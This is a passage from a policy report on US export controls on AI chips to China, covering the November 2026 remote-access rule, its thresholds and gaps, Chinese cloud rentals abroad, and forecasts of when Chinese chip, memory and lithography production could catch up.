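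*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* also gives a range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, and says the true figure is probably near the lower bound if press reports are accurate. The upper bound is what Chinese companies could be renting after subtracting what American AI labs rent. It would have been almost half of the world's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025, so it is best read as a sign of how little anyone knows about who the customers are.

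TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes a $2.5 billion deal for computing capacity in Malaysia. That would pay for about 80,000 H100-equivalents at the $31,000 each that Epoch AI estimates for CoreWeave's Norwegian site. Eight such deals would account for most of the lower bound.

Renting computing power abroad matters much more to Chinese companies than to the world totals. If the world's stock grew from 20 million to 66 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 1 million rented ones would be 1.5% of it, too little to change the American share much. But Chinese developers would lose between a fifth and a third of their computing power if they could no longer rent abroad.

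### What the projection assumes

IFP published its projection in October 2026, a month before the new rule. Авдеев (2026) reports in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* that the projection combines chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. IFP expects American-designed chips to supply about 65% of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million H100-equivalents, about half of them rented.

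The figures for 2027 assume that the trends from before the rule continue, as the Korean reporter 정 (2026) explains in *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. They show what would happen if Washington had done nothing, so 2.8 million is no longer suitable as a forecast. 정 also reports IFP's estimates that 24% of Chinese computing power currently comes from rentals and 22% from smuggling. One million out of 4.6 million is 22%, not the 24% given for rentals, so the percentages may refer to a slightly different date.

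Two checks suggest that the projection was reasonable. A 22% share for smuggling is about 1 million H100-equivalents, within the 0.9 to 1.2 million implied by the smuggling estimates in the previous section. Data centres also had enough room for the rented chips. Structure Research, cited by Caijing, found that contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. That 2.3 gigawatts could power about 2.8 million H100-equivalents if it were all used for B200s as efficient as those in Norway. Some of the capacity is for other customers and ordinary cloud work, and contracted buildings may not exist yet, but Johor is only one of several places where Chinese firms rent.

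### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept its view that a cloud service is not in itself an export, and regulated the chips instead. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre if the supplier knows the site will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS will review applications case by case.

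The requirement also covers changes of use, so a data centre that buys chips for European customers needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese customer. Suppliers cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content. They also have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to an operator that wants to expand, but less so to one that already has all the chips it needs, since it would lose only upgrades and replacements.

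A separate provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the reports are monthly.

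The exemption covers only this country-based requirement. An American cloud company can bring chips into Johor without a country licence but still needs a remote-access licence if it rents more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers.

### Working out the threshold

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. To convert this into chips, divide it by the TPP of one chip:

H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 chips

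B300: 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 = 222 chips

A data centre could rent out 27 servers with eight B300s each, or three racks of 72, and stay just below the threshold. One more server or rack would put it over. The 222 chips need less than half a megawatt of power, so a 100-megawatt data centre would exceed the threshold by renting half a percent of its capacity to Chinese firms.

Epoch AI's 8-bit rating of 2.5 H100s per B300 is the wrong H100-equivalent to use here. It would put the limit at 303 B300s, but 300 B300s have a TPP of 16.2 million, 35% above the threshold.

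A future chip with twice the B300's TPP would reach the threshold at 111 chips.

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked so they can share work and data as a single system. The table applies the remote-access threshold to some simple cases.

| B300s rented to Chinese firms | TPP | Remote-access licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at one site | 10.8 million | No |
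| 150 at each of two linked sites | 16.2 million in total | Yes |
| 150 at each of two separate sites | 8.1 million per site | No |
| 100 to each of three firms at one site | 16.2 million in total | Probably |
| 5,000 at one site, used only to recommend products to shoppers | 270 million | No |

The fourth case is uncertain because the law firms describe it differently. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power for Chinese "companies", which suggests that all of a site's Chinese customers are counted together, while Wiley Rein refers to "an entity", which could mean that each customer is counted separately.

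A Chinese company could rent 200 chips at each of 50 unconnected sites without triggering the requirement. That would help it run finished models or do many small experiments. It would help little with training a large model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites would probably make them count as linked.

### What stays open

Data centres in the United States are the largest gap in the licence requirement, which applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries but not to chips that stay in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment warned in May 2026 that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American ones, and recommended closing both routes together. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over both.

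The new rule could lead Chinese and American customers to swap places. Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and every American customer that moves to Asia frees capacity in the United States that a Chinese firm could rent. There is no public evidence that this has happened on a large scale, but assessors should check for it before treating a fall in Asian rentals as a fall in Chinese computing power.

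The last case in the table is another gap. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the world's largest. A data centre operator can see how many chips a customer uses more easily than what the customer is computing, so a company could train a language model on chips it had rented for recommendations.

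BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing services need licences. Morrison Foerster regards the treatment of existing recommender services as unsettled, and advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Raising the threshold tenfold would allow 2,222 B300s per site, and a narrow definition of "linked" would let neighbouring buildings count separately.

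### Early effects

Several reports from November 2026 describe events, while others give companies' expectations. The table relies on Kok and colleagues, 정, and Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026).

| Report | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance | Happened | Kok and colleagues |
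| At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to South-east Asia | Happened, according to a Maybank analyst | Kok and colleagues |
| DAMAC, an Emirati company that reportedly supplies Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia | Happened | 정 |
| The hourly rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 to $7.19 in under a month | Happened | Stan |
| Z.ai had trouble developing GLM-5.5, a model due in November | Happened, but the cause is unclear | 정 |
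| Tencent's next generation of Hunyuan models could take longer to develop | Forecast by its president | Kok and colleagues |
| Alibaba could reduce its long-term target for data-centre expansion | Forecast by its chief executive | Kok and colleagues |
| The time between Moonshot's major models could rise from six months to more than a year | Forecast, if it loses all foreign capacity | 정 |

The events mostly affect future capacity. A paused loan or a suspended delivery delays or prevents the opening of a new data centre, but it does not reduce the computing power Chinese companies already rent. Existing services can continue until February, so the full effect on training will not be visible before then.

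Some of the pressure began before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia was making its partners keep 51% of their capacity for customers outside China. Three days later, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) described companies hurrying to reserve foreign capacity because they feared that a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive would lead to tighter controls. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) adds that DeepSeek cut off long conversations and limited daily use for people who don't pay. Those limits, also reported in November, are better evidence that DeepSeek was short of chips than that the new rule had caused the shortage.

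Prices are more informative. The B300's rent rose by 70% in a year before falling by 7%, so demand outside China remains strong. Inside China, hardware prices rose. Downing reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a B300 system, and Stan reports up to $3.4 million for a server about two weeks later. If the server holds eight chips, $3.4 million equals almost seven years of rent at the international price. An effective restriction should lower rents abroad and raise hardware prices in China, but Nvidia's own crackdown would have had the same effect.

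The damage will probably be uneven. Benjamin Ho of Maybank expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best, because they invested early in data centres at home. Moonshot and MiniMax own less data-centre capacity and might have to rent from their rivals. According to Kok and colleagues, companies such as DeepSeek already face waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

### How much computing power the rule could remove

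IFP projects that, without rentals, Chinese companies will go from 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 6 million at the end of 2027. To estimate the effect of rentals, the table adds different amounts of rented computing power to that 6 million.

| Rentals during 2027 | Rented at the end of 2027 | Total | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow as IFP projected | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 91% |
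| Stay at the 2026 level | 1 million | 7 million | 52% |
| Fall by half | 0.5 million | 6.5 million | 41% |
| End completely | 0 | 6 million | 30% |

Even if the rule stopped all rentals, Chinese firms would have more computing power at the end of 2027 than a year earlier, though 32% less than IFP projected. Most of that shortfall would come from preventing growth rather than ending existing contracts, so the halted deliveries may matter more than the February deadline.

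These totals assume that the other sources grow as IFP expected. Smuggling could increase if companies that can no longer rent are willing to pay more for chips in China. It could also decrease, because the new licence requirements cover several of the countries that smugglers use.

### Whether to allow rentals

The argument for allowing rentals is that they bring in money, let American officials see what Chinese companies are doing, and leave the chips where someone can switch them off. Selling H200s to China would give up the last two advantages. The argument's strength depends on who owns the data centre and whether other customers want the chips.

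One million H100-equivalents (about 400,000 B300s) would earn $25 billion a year at the late-November rent, or $16 billion at the rent of a year earlier. Long contracts are usually cheaper, so actual revenue is probably lower. But much of the money goes to Asian companies, which can look for other tenants. Nvidia also has other buyers, since Stan reports waits of 26 to 40 weeks for new B300 orders. The United States would lose much more if chips became plentiful and Chinese firms were the main customers left.

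The US government knew little about these rentals. BIS began to map them only in August 2026, and the upper estimate of their size was 13 times the lower one. Malaysian and Thai operators had little reason to tell Washington who their customers were. Licensing could improve this, because BIS can ask applicants about their customers and make reporting a condition of the licence. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) considers a middle path likelier than either a purely transactional approach to China or strict enforcement, and licensing some rentals would fit that path.

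The power to cut off rented chips is real, as the speed of the November disruption suggests, but a company that loses access keeps every model it has already trained on them. The threat of a cut-off is therefore most useful against work that needs continuous computing power, such as serving a model to millions of users, but Chinese companies mostly do that work at home.

The case for closing the route is that a B300 in Johor does the same calculations for a Chinese developer as one in Shenzhen. Rentals would have supplied 43% of the growth that IFP projected for 2027, and leaving them alone would have made the controls on chip sales less effective each year. Because other customers are waiting for the chips, the restriction should reduce Chinese computing power at a fairly low cost to American companies. This assumes that BIS does not license most of the rentals and that Chinese firms do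 not move to data centres in the United States.

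## Forecasting when China could close the gap

Forecasts of when the American lead in AI chips will end can differ by ten years or more, partly because forecasters mean different things by "end". Huawei could sell a chip as good as Nvidia's but make far too few of them. Chinese companies could also stop needing American chips while the United States still produced ten times as much computing power.

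### What would count as the end

The table lists six definitions. For each one, the gap is the factor by which China would have to gain on the United States, or on its own demand, to meet it.

| The lead ends when | Gap in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips are as powerful | 6.75 | Nvidia B300 against Huawei Ascend 950, 4-bit speed |
| Chinese factories produce as much computing power each year | About 25 | Nvidia against Huawei |
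| China has as much installed computing power | About 7 | Shares by location, 72% against 10% |
| Chinese factories can meet Chinese demand | About 4 | IFP's projected growth for 2027 against Chinese output in 2026 |
| China has enough left over to export widely | More than 4 | Home demand plus foreign demand |
| One Chinese lab can match the largest American training runs | Possibly none | Size of the largest cluster |

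The gap in installed computing power is smaller than the gap in chip output because many of the chips in China are American. It would widen if those imports stopped.

The last definition comes from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which argues that national totals matter less than how many chips a single lab can assemble. It judged that China had enough chips to match a cluster of about 100,000, the size of xAI's in Memphis at the time. By that test the American lead had already ended, but it could return if training one leading model takes millions of chips by 2030, as estimates cited by CSIS suggest it could.

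Self-sufficiency depends on demand as well as supply. Beijing could reach it early by banning imports, but Chinese companies would then have less computing power. Exports are also partly a political choice. Huawei, for example, bid for the Egyptian contract while customers at home were waiting for chips.

### The catch-up formula

If output on both sides grows at a steady rate, then

years to catch up = ln(gap) ÷ ln(Chinese growth factor ÷ American growth factor)

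A growth factor of 2 means that output doubles every year. With a 25-fold gap, Chinese output tripling each year and American output doubling, the answer is

ln(25) ÷ ln(3 ÷ 2) = 3.22 ÷ 0.405 = 7.9 years

Starting from 2026, that would put equal output in 2034. The next table keeps the 25-fold gap and changes the growth factors.

| Chinese growth factor | American factor 1.5 | American factor 2 | American factor 2.5 |
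|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 years | Never | Never |
| 2.5 | 6 years | 14 years | Never |
| 3 | 5 years | 8 years | 18 years |
| 4 | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |

However fast China's output grows, it can catch up only if it grows faster than American output. If both double, the ratio stays at 25 and the difference in computing power doubles.

The forecast depends more on the growth rates than on the starting gap. Doubling the gap to 50 adds less than two years to the eight-year estimate, while lowering the Chinese growth factor from 3 to 2.5 adds more than six. An assessor should spend more effort estimating the growth rates than working out whether Huawei is 20 or 30 times behind today.

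China would match the American installed stock of chips later than it matched American output, because the United States has more chips from earlier years. If a country's output grows by a constant factor g each year, its total output to date is its latest year's output times g ÷ (g − 1). This multiplier is 2 for a country that doubles its output each year and 1.5 for one that triples it. In the eight-year example, China would need about nine more months to match the American stock, if neither side retired or imported any chips.

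The American growth factor is the growth in the number of chips multiplied by the growth in performance per chip. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) finds that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, or grown by a factor of 1.62 a year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chip sales will rise by 31% in 2026, from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. Multiplying 1.62 by 1.31 gives an American growth factor of about 2.1.

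Nvidia's headline figures would give a much higher growth rate. Some of the advertised progress comes from using fewer bits per number, from 16 to 8 and then 4, and Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that this could continue. Extending that trend would exaggerate future American growth.

### Epoch AI's forecast to 2030

Epoch AI forecasts how much computing power Huawei could produce if it had only Chinese HBM. Epoch assumes that CXMT raises its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It also assumes that Huawei's share of that memory falls from 75% to 65% as Cambricon, Alibaba and other chip designers compete for it, and that XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, adds a tenth as much, all of it for Huawei.

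| H100-equivalents produced | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 23 million | Nearly 100 million | Not forecast |
| Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | Just under 1 million | 12 to 18 million, if all goes well |
| Huawei, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | Not forecast | About 11 million | Not forecast |

If Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, its output would be about 1% of Nvidia's or less through 2028. This estimate excludes chips that use slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. If Huawei kept making 750,000 of those chips a year, including them would raise its 2028 output to only about 1.4% of Nvidia's.

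The smuggling case is meant as an extreme, and Epoch AI calls it implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte. The Shenzhen broker's figures imply a price of over $100 a gigabyte, which would bring the cost to more than $260 billion. Even with that memory, Huawei would produce only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

The 2030 scenario is a rough calculation with generous inputs. It assumes that Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month, though another estimate puts the total at 1.4 million, and that 30% of them are used for HBM. The specifications for the Ascend 980 are guesses, since Huawei has not described the chip. Even so, the resulting output is only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's output in 2028. If Nvidia's output doubled in both 2029 and 2030, it would reach about 400 million H100-equivalents, which is 22 to 33 times the output in the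 scenario and much the same gap as today.

### Turning the forecast into dates

The gap and the growth rate in a forecast should come from the same series, but forecasts commonly mix them. Huawei's total output in 2026, including chips with foreign or slower memory, is about 25 times smaller than Nvidia's, and it would have to roughly double each year to reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents by 2030. Output using only Chinese HBM is almost 200 times smaller than Nvidia's and would have to more than triple each year to reach the same level. The encouraging eight-year answer combines the 25-fold gap from the first series with the tripling from the second, so neither series supports it.

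The next table uses consistent pairs. The first two rows extend the 2026–2028 trend in Epoch AI's forecast, and the last two start from that forecast's optimistic scenario for 2030.

| Scenario | Starting gap | Gap shrinks each year by a factor of | Equal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues, measured by computing power | 100 in 2028 | 1.4 | About 2041 |
| Trend continues, measured by memory bandwidth | 32 in 2028 | 1.5 | About 2037 |
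| Optimistic 2030, then Chinese output triples yearly and Nvidia's doubles | 22 to 33 in 2030 | 1.5 | 2038 or 2039 |
| Optimistic 2030, but Nvidia grows only 50% a year after 2028 | 13 to 19 in 2030 | 2 | About 2034 |

The dates are useful mainly for comparison, because nobody can know growth rates so far ahead and few industries keep tripling their output for a decade. Measuring memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory) instead of computing power brings the date forward by about four years, because Huawei's chips are less far behind in memory. A slowdown at Nvidia has a similar effect, and it could happen without any Chinese breakthrough, for instance if American cloud companies could no longer finance their spending.

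### Why the limit moves from memory to chips

In 2026 Huawei's main problem is memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028, as Chinese factories make more HBM and waste less of it. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of HBM would grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold, so the gap in total computing power would only halve, to about 100-fold.

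Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows because its processors are improving faster than memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the memory size and bandwidth of Nvidia's chips double only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than half as fast as their computing power. Nvidia is also short of HBM and may put less of it in each chip. According to early reports, the Rubin Ultra, now expected in 2028, would have about a terabyte of memory, but Epoch AI's central estimate is now 256 gigabytes.

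That estimate strongly affects the forecast. If Nvidia used 512 gigabytes per chip without making the processor faster, the same supply of HBM would make half as many chips, and Huawei's share would double to about 2%.

Huawei could also put less memory in each chip, but it would then need more logic dies from SMIC. In the earlier Ascend 950 example, each wafer yields about 25 chips, of which 80% survive packaging, providing roughly 10 H100-equivalents. At that rate, producing 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year would take 100,000 to 150,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's advanced capacity to be 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, for all its customers. SMIC's planned N+5 process, which fits 45% more transistors in the same area, would reduce the need to between 70,000 and 100,000. Logic production would therefore soon limit how many more AI chips China could make from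 a large increase in its memory supply.

Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each generation until the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package, because SMIC's transistors will hardly shrink. The 970 would nearly match Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, so Huawei would still be about four years behind.

If chips improve by a factor of 1.62 a year, a constant four-year delay keeps American chips ahead of Chinese ones by a factor of about 7, close to the present ratio. The ratio will vary with release dates, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about 17.5 in 2027, when Nvidia will have a new generation on sale and Huawei may not.

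### More pessimistic and more optimistic forecasts

McGuire's forecast for the Council on Foreign Relations ends in 2027 and uses a simpler method. He multiplies the chip performance in each company's published plans by assumed production, then compares the totals.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
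| Huawei's chips, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case Huawei's share falls to 1% in 2027. McGuire and Epoch AI agree on about 1% partly by coincidence, because McGuire does not model the supply of memory. He projects many more Huawei chips than Chinese HBM alone could supply, and faster growth for Nvidia. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips for Huawei, midway between McGuire's two cases, and 5.9 million for Nvidia, 13% below his figure. Both differences favour China but are far too small to change his conclusion.

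Patel and colleagues are much more optimistic about China's production of logic chips. They wrote that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them, and that Huawei was building its own factories. If SMIC used all that capacity for Ascend dies in 2027, and memory and packaging were unlimited, 80,000 wafers a month at 10 H100-equivalents per wafer would provide almost 10 million H100-equivalents that year. That is about a fifth of what Nvidia would make on Epoch AI's trend. Higher yields or Huawei's own factories could raise this share. But SMIC would have to stop making phone processors and all other advanced chips, so 20% is close to a ceiling unless SMIC improves a great deal.

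The most optimistic Chinese plans are for technology rather than production volume. They include a working EUV machine by 2028 and, by 2031, chips that match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process.

### Chinese lithography machines

Chinese engineers finished a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*, which draws on a Reuters investigation from that December. Former ASML engineers built it through reverse engineering, partly with components from old ASML machines. At the time of the report, it could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants it to make one by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic, according to another excerpt from the Reuters investigation posted on the industry forum SemiWiki.

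ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but commercial chip production with them began only in 2019. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses this history as a base rate. It adds ASML's 12 to 14 years to the date of China's 2025 prototype, which puts large-scale commercial use in China between 2037 and 2039. The paper recommends the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast.

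Later news has not brought that date closer. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Its output was 15 watts (Li, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026), far below what a factory needs, and the light source is only one part of the machine. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suggests that such announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless (Jo, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, 2026).

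The investment bank UBS also thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Much of the apparent disagreement over EUV arises because forecasts use different milestones.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
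| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | "Pre-commercial" machines | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Commercial light source | 2029 to 2031 |
| UBS | EUV machines | After 2036 |
| Low and colleagues, from the prototype | Large-scale commercial use | 2037 to 2039 |

All six could be right. As Low and colleagues point out, ASML's own machines were "pre-commercial" for 13 years.

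China could move faster than ASML did. Its engineers know which approaches worked and can skip dead ends such as ASML's attempt to make EUV light with xenon. They can hire ASML's former staff, steal its secrets and take its older machines apart. The state will pay for development that no private company would finance, and AI may speed up some of the research. But ASML could rely on the world's best suppliers of mirrors and lasers, and on TSMC, Samsung and Intel to test its machines. Chinese suppliers have less experience, and they have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coatings that even DUV machines need. A delay in one component can hold up the whole machine.

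Immersion DUV machines are the nearer prospect. Potkin reported for Reuters in July 2026 that the state-owned company Aishengna had begun making them in Shanghai (*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). Aishengna planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. ASML makes 130 a year, according to James (2026), *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

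Twenty machines could still matter if they were good enough. In the earlier illustration, a DUV machine that made 100,000 exposures a month could process 2,500 advanced wafers, so twenty could process 50,000, slightly more than SMIC's estimated advanced capacity at the end of 2025. But according to Potkin's source, Aishengna's machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan warned that a handful of machines is little evidence of speed, accuracy and reliability over thousands of production runs.

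UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines between 2028 and 2031. Low and colleagues expect large-scale commercial use of such machines for 7-nanometre chips in the mid-2030s. That milestone is harder to reach, because a machine accurate enough for 28-nanometre chips may not be accurate enough for the repeated patterning that 7-nanometre chips require. They published a month before the news about Aishengna, which is some reason to favour the earlier part of their range. Senior Chinese academics and industry executives have proposed only a trial 7-nanometre line with all-Chinese equipment by about 2030.

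Domestic DUV machines would do more to keep Chinese production going than to close the gap. They would let SMIC expand even if the Netherlands stopped all sales, but its transistors would be no smaller than those it can already print with ASML's machines.

### Other toolmakers and CXMT

Chinese companies have made more progress with other chipmaking tools. YMTC, a maker of flash memory, bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022. TrendForce reports that YMTC is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools. Goldman Sachs expects spending on factory equipment in China to rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028, which would give local toolmakers a growing market.

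James reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, but KLA is a weak benchmark because it mainly makes inspection tools. Applied Materials and Lam Research would be better comparisons.

CXMT's expansion could change the forecast sooner than new lithography machines could. CXMT raised about $4 billion in a share sale in July and is speeding up factory construction (Li, 2026, *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month*). In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that it would have a capacity of 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. Analysts now expect it to triple its capacity by then, which would mean about 1 million wafers a month.

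More wafers don't guarantee more HBM. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, could begin in 2027. Risk production means making early batches before the process is fully proven. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported in October that only 20% to 30% of the output worked. Raising the yield from 25% to 50% would double the supply without any extra wafers, so an assessor should follow CXMT's yields at least as closely as its new factories. Starting production at such a low yield shows how badly Chinese customers need the memory. In November, Downing reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

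### LogicFolding and memory-saving algorithms

Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, which also shortens some of the wires inside a chip. It calls this LogicFolding. Huawei says its first phone chip built this way, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per unit area, uses 41% less power and runs 13% faster. The chip doesn't achieve the last two gains at the same time, because Huawei measured the power saving at a lower speed.

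An AI chip will be much harder to fold into two layers than a phone chip. An Ascend draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, so it is much harder to cool. Yield is also a bigger problem. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, only about 1% of two-layer stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, unless the factory tested the dies before stacking them.

Huawei plans to raise transistor density slowly, from 238 million per square millimetre in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, and then sharply to 400 million in 2031. Two full layers of SMIC's logic could hold only about 310 million per square millimetre, so the 2031 target probably requires a third layer or denser transistors. Export controls cover some of the tools for adding a third layer. Nvidia is due to stack logic with much smaller transistors in 2028, two years before Huawei's first folded Ascend chip.

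Even if LogicFolding succeeded completely, it would not get much more computing power from each of SMIC's wafers, because a chip with two layers needs two layers' worth of silicon. It would make each chip more powerful, which would help most if memory or packaging were scarce and wafers plentiful.

New algorithms could help China sooner. If AI models needed to read their memory less often, Huawei could build more chips like the 950PR, which uses ordinary memory. CXMT makes more than ten times as many wafers of ordinary memory as of HBM, so Huawei's output would then be limited mainly by SMIC's wafers, to about a fifth of Nvidia's output on the figures for 2027. Nvidia could use the same algorithms to ease its own HBM shortage, which would lower that share again. Huawei's published plans through 2029 show no general move away from HBM, but it could change them if HBM stayed scarce.

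### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts from recent years have been wrong in both directions.

| Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts doubted that SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips with its older machines | SMIC makes them in volume | Too low |
| US Commerce Department, June 2025: China will make 200,000 AI chips that year | Later estimates run from 400,000 to about 800,000 | Probably too low |
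| Patel and colleagues, September 2025: fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM | Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, half of them with slower memory | Probably too low |
| A report relayed by CSIS: Huawei aims for 5-nanometre EUV production by 2026 | No known working chip from a Chinese EUV machine | Too high |
| A shareholder in the toolmaker SMEE, December 2023: SMEE has a machine for 28-nanometre chips | SMEE was still years from a viable product in June 2026 | Too high |
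| Chinese memory bandwidth could match Western chips in the next generation | The gap widened from 2.5 to 5.5 | Too high |
| China will remain at least one generation behind in AI hardware | It has | Right so far |

The last two forecasts come from Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. They projected the bandwidth of Chinese chips from its growth of 24% a year, against 13% elsewhere, but warned that controls on HBM could hinder that growth. Nvidia then went from 8 terabytes a second to 22 in one generation, while Huawei reached only 4. This mistake is common because a single new product can change a trend based on a few chips. They also relayed an expectation that Huawei would launch an Ascend 920 in late 2025, but its next chip was the 950, in 2026.

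Forecasters underestimated what Chinese companies could do with things they already had, such as older ASML machines, stockpiled parts and ordinary memory. Claims about new Chinese machines were far too optimistic about timing. Seven forecasts are too few to measure either bias, but they suggest that forecasters should allow for Huawei producing more than expected over the next year or two, and add years to any announced date for a new lithography machine.

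Vague wording makes forecasts hard to check. Low and colleagues criticise a 2021 expert survey for this, and note that answers on forecasting sites such as Metaculus change with the wording of the question. "Will China have its own DUV machine by 2030?" could already count as answered. A better question would be whether, by the end of 2030, SMIC will process at least 10,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below, using Chinese machines to print the finest layers. Teardowns and customs records could help answer this, and a yes would mean China could expand its production of AI chips without ASML.

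## Testing whether the controls speed up Chinese substitutes

The forecasts in the previous section treat China's effort to replace American technology as given. Critics think the controls increase that effort, so that protecting the American lead today makes it smaller later. If they are right, counting the chips that China goes without this year doesn't capture the controls' full effect on the lead.

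### The argument that controls defeat themselves

A Chinese company that can't buy an Nvidia chip buys a Huawei one. Huawei can spend the revenue on research, and its engineers learn from the faults that customers report. Customers also write software for Huawei's chips, which makes them less likely to go back to Nvidia. American firms lose sales that would have paid for their own research. *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that each dollar of American sales in China takes a dollar away from Chinese firms and adds it to American innovation.

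Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of this view. He told the Associated Press that Chinese competitors had become "giants" (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China as US export controls*, 2026). In December he argued that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). A day later he told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

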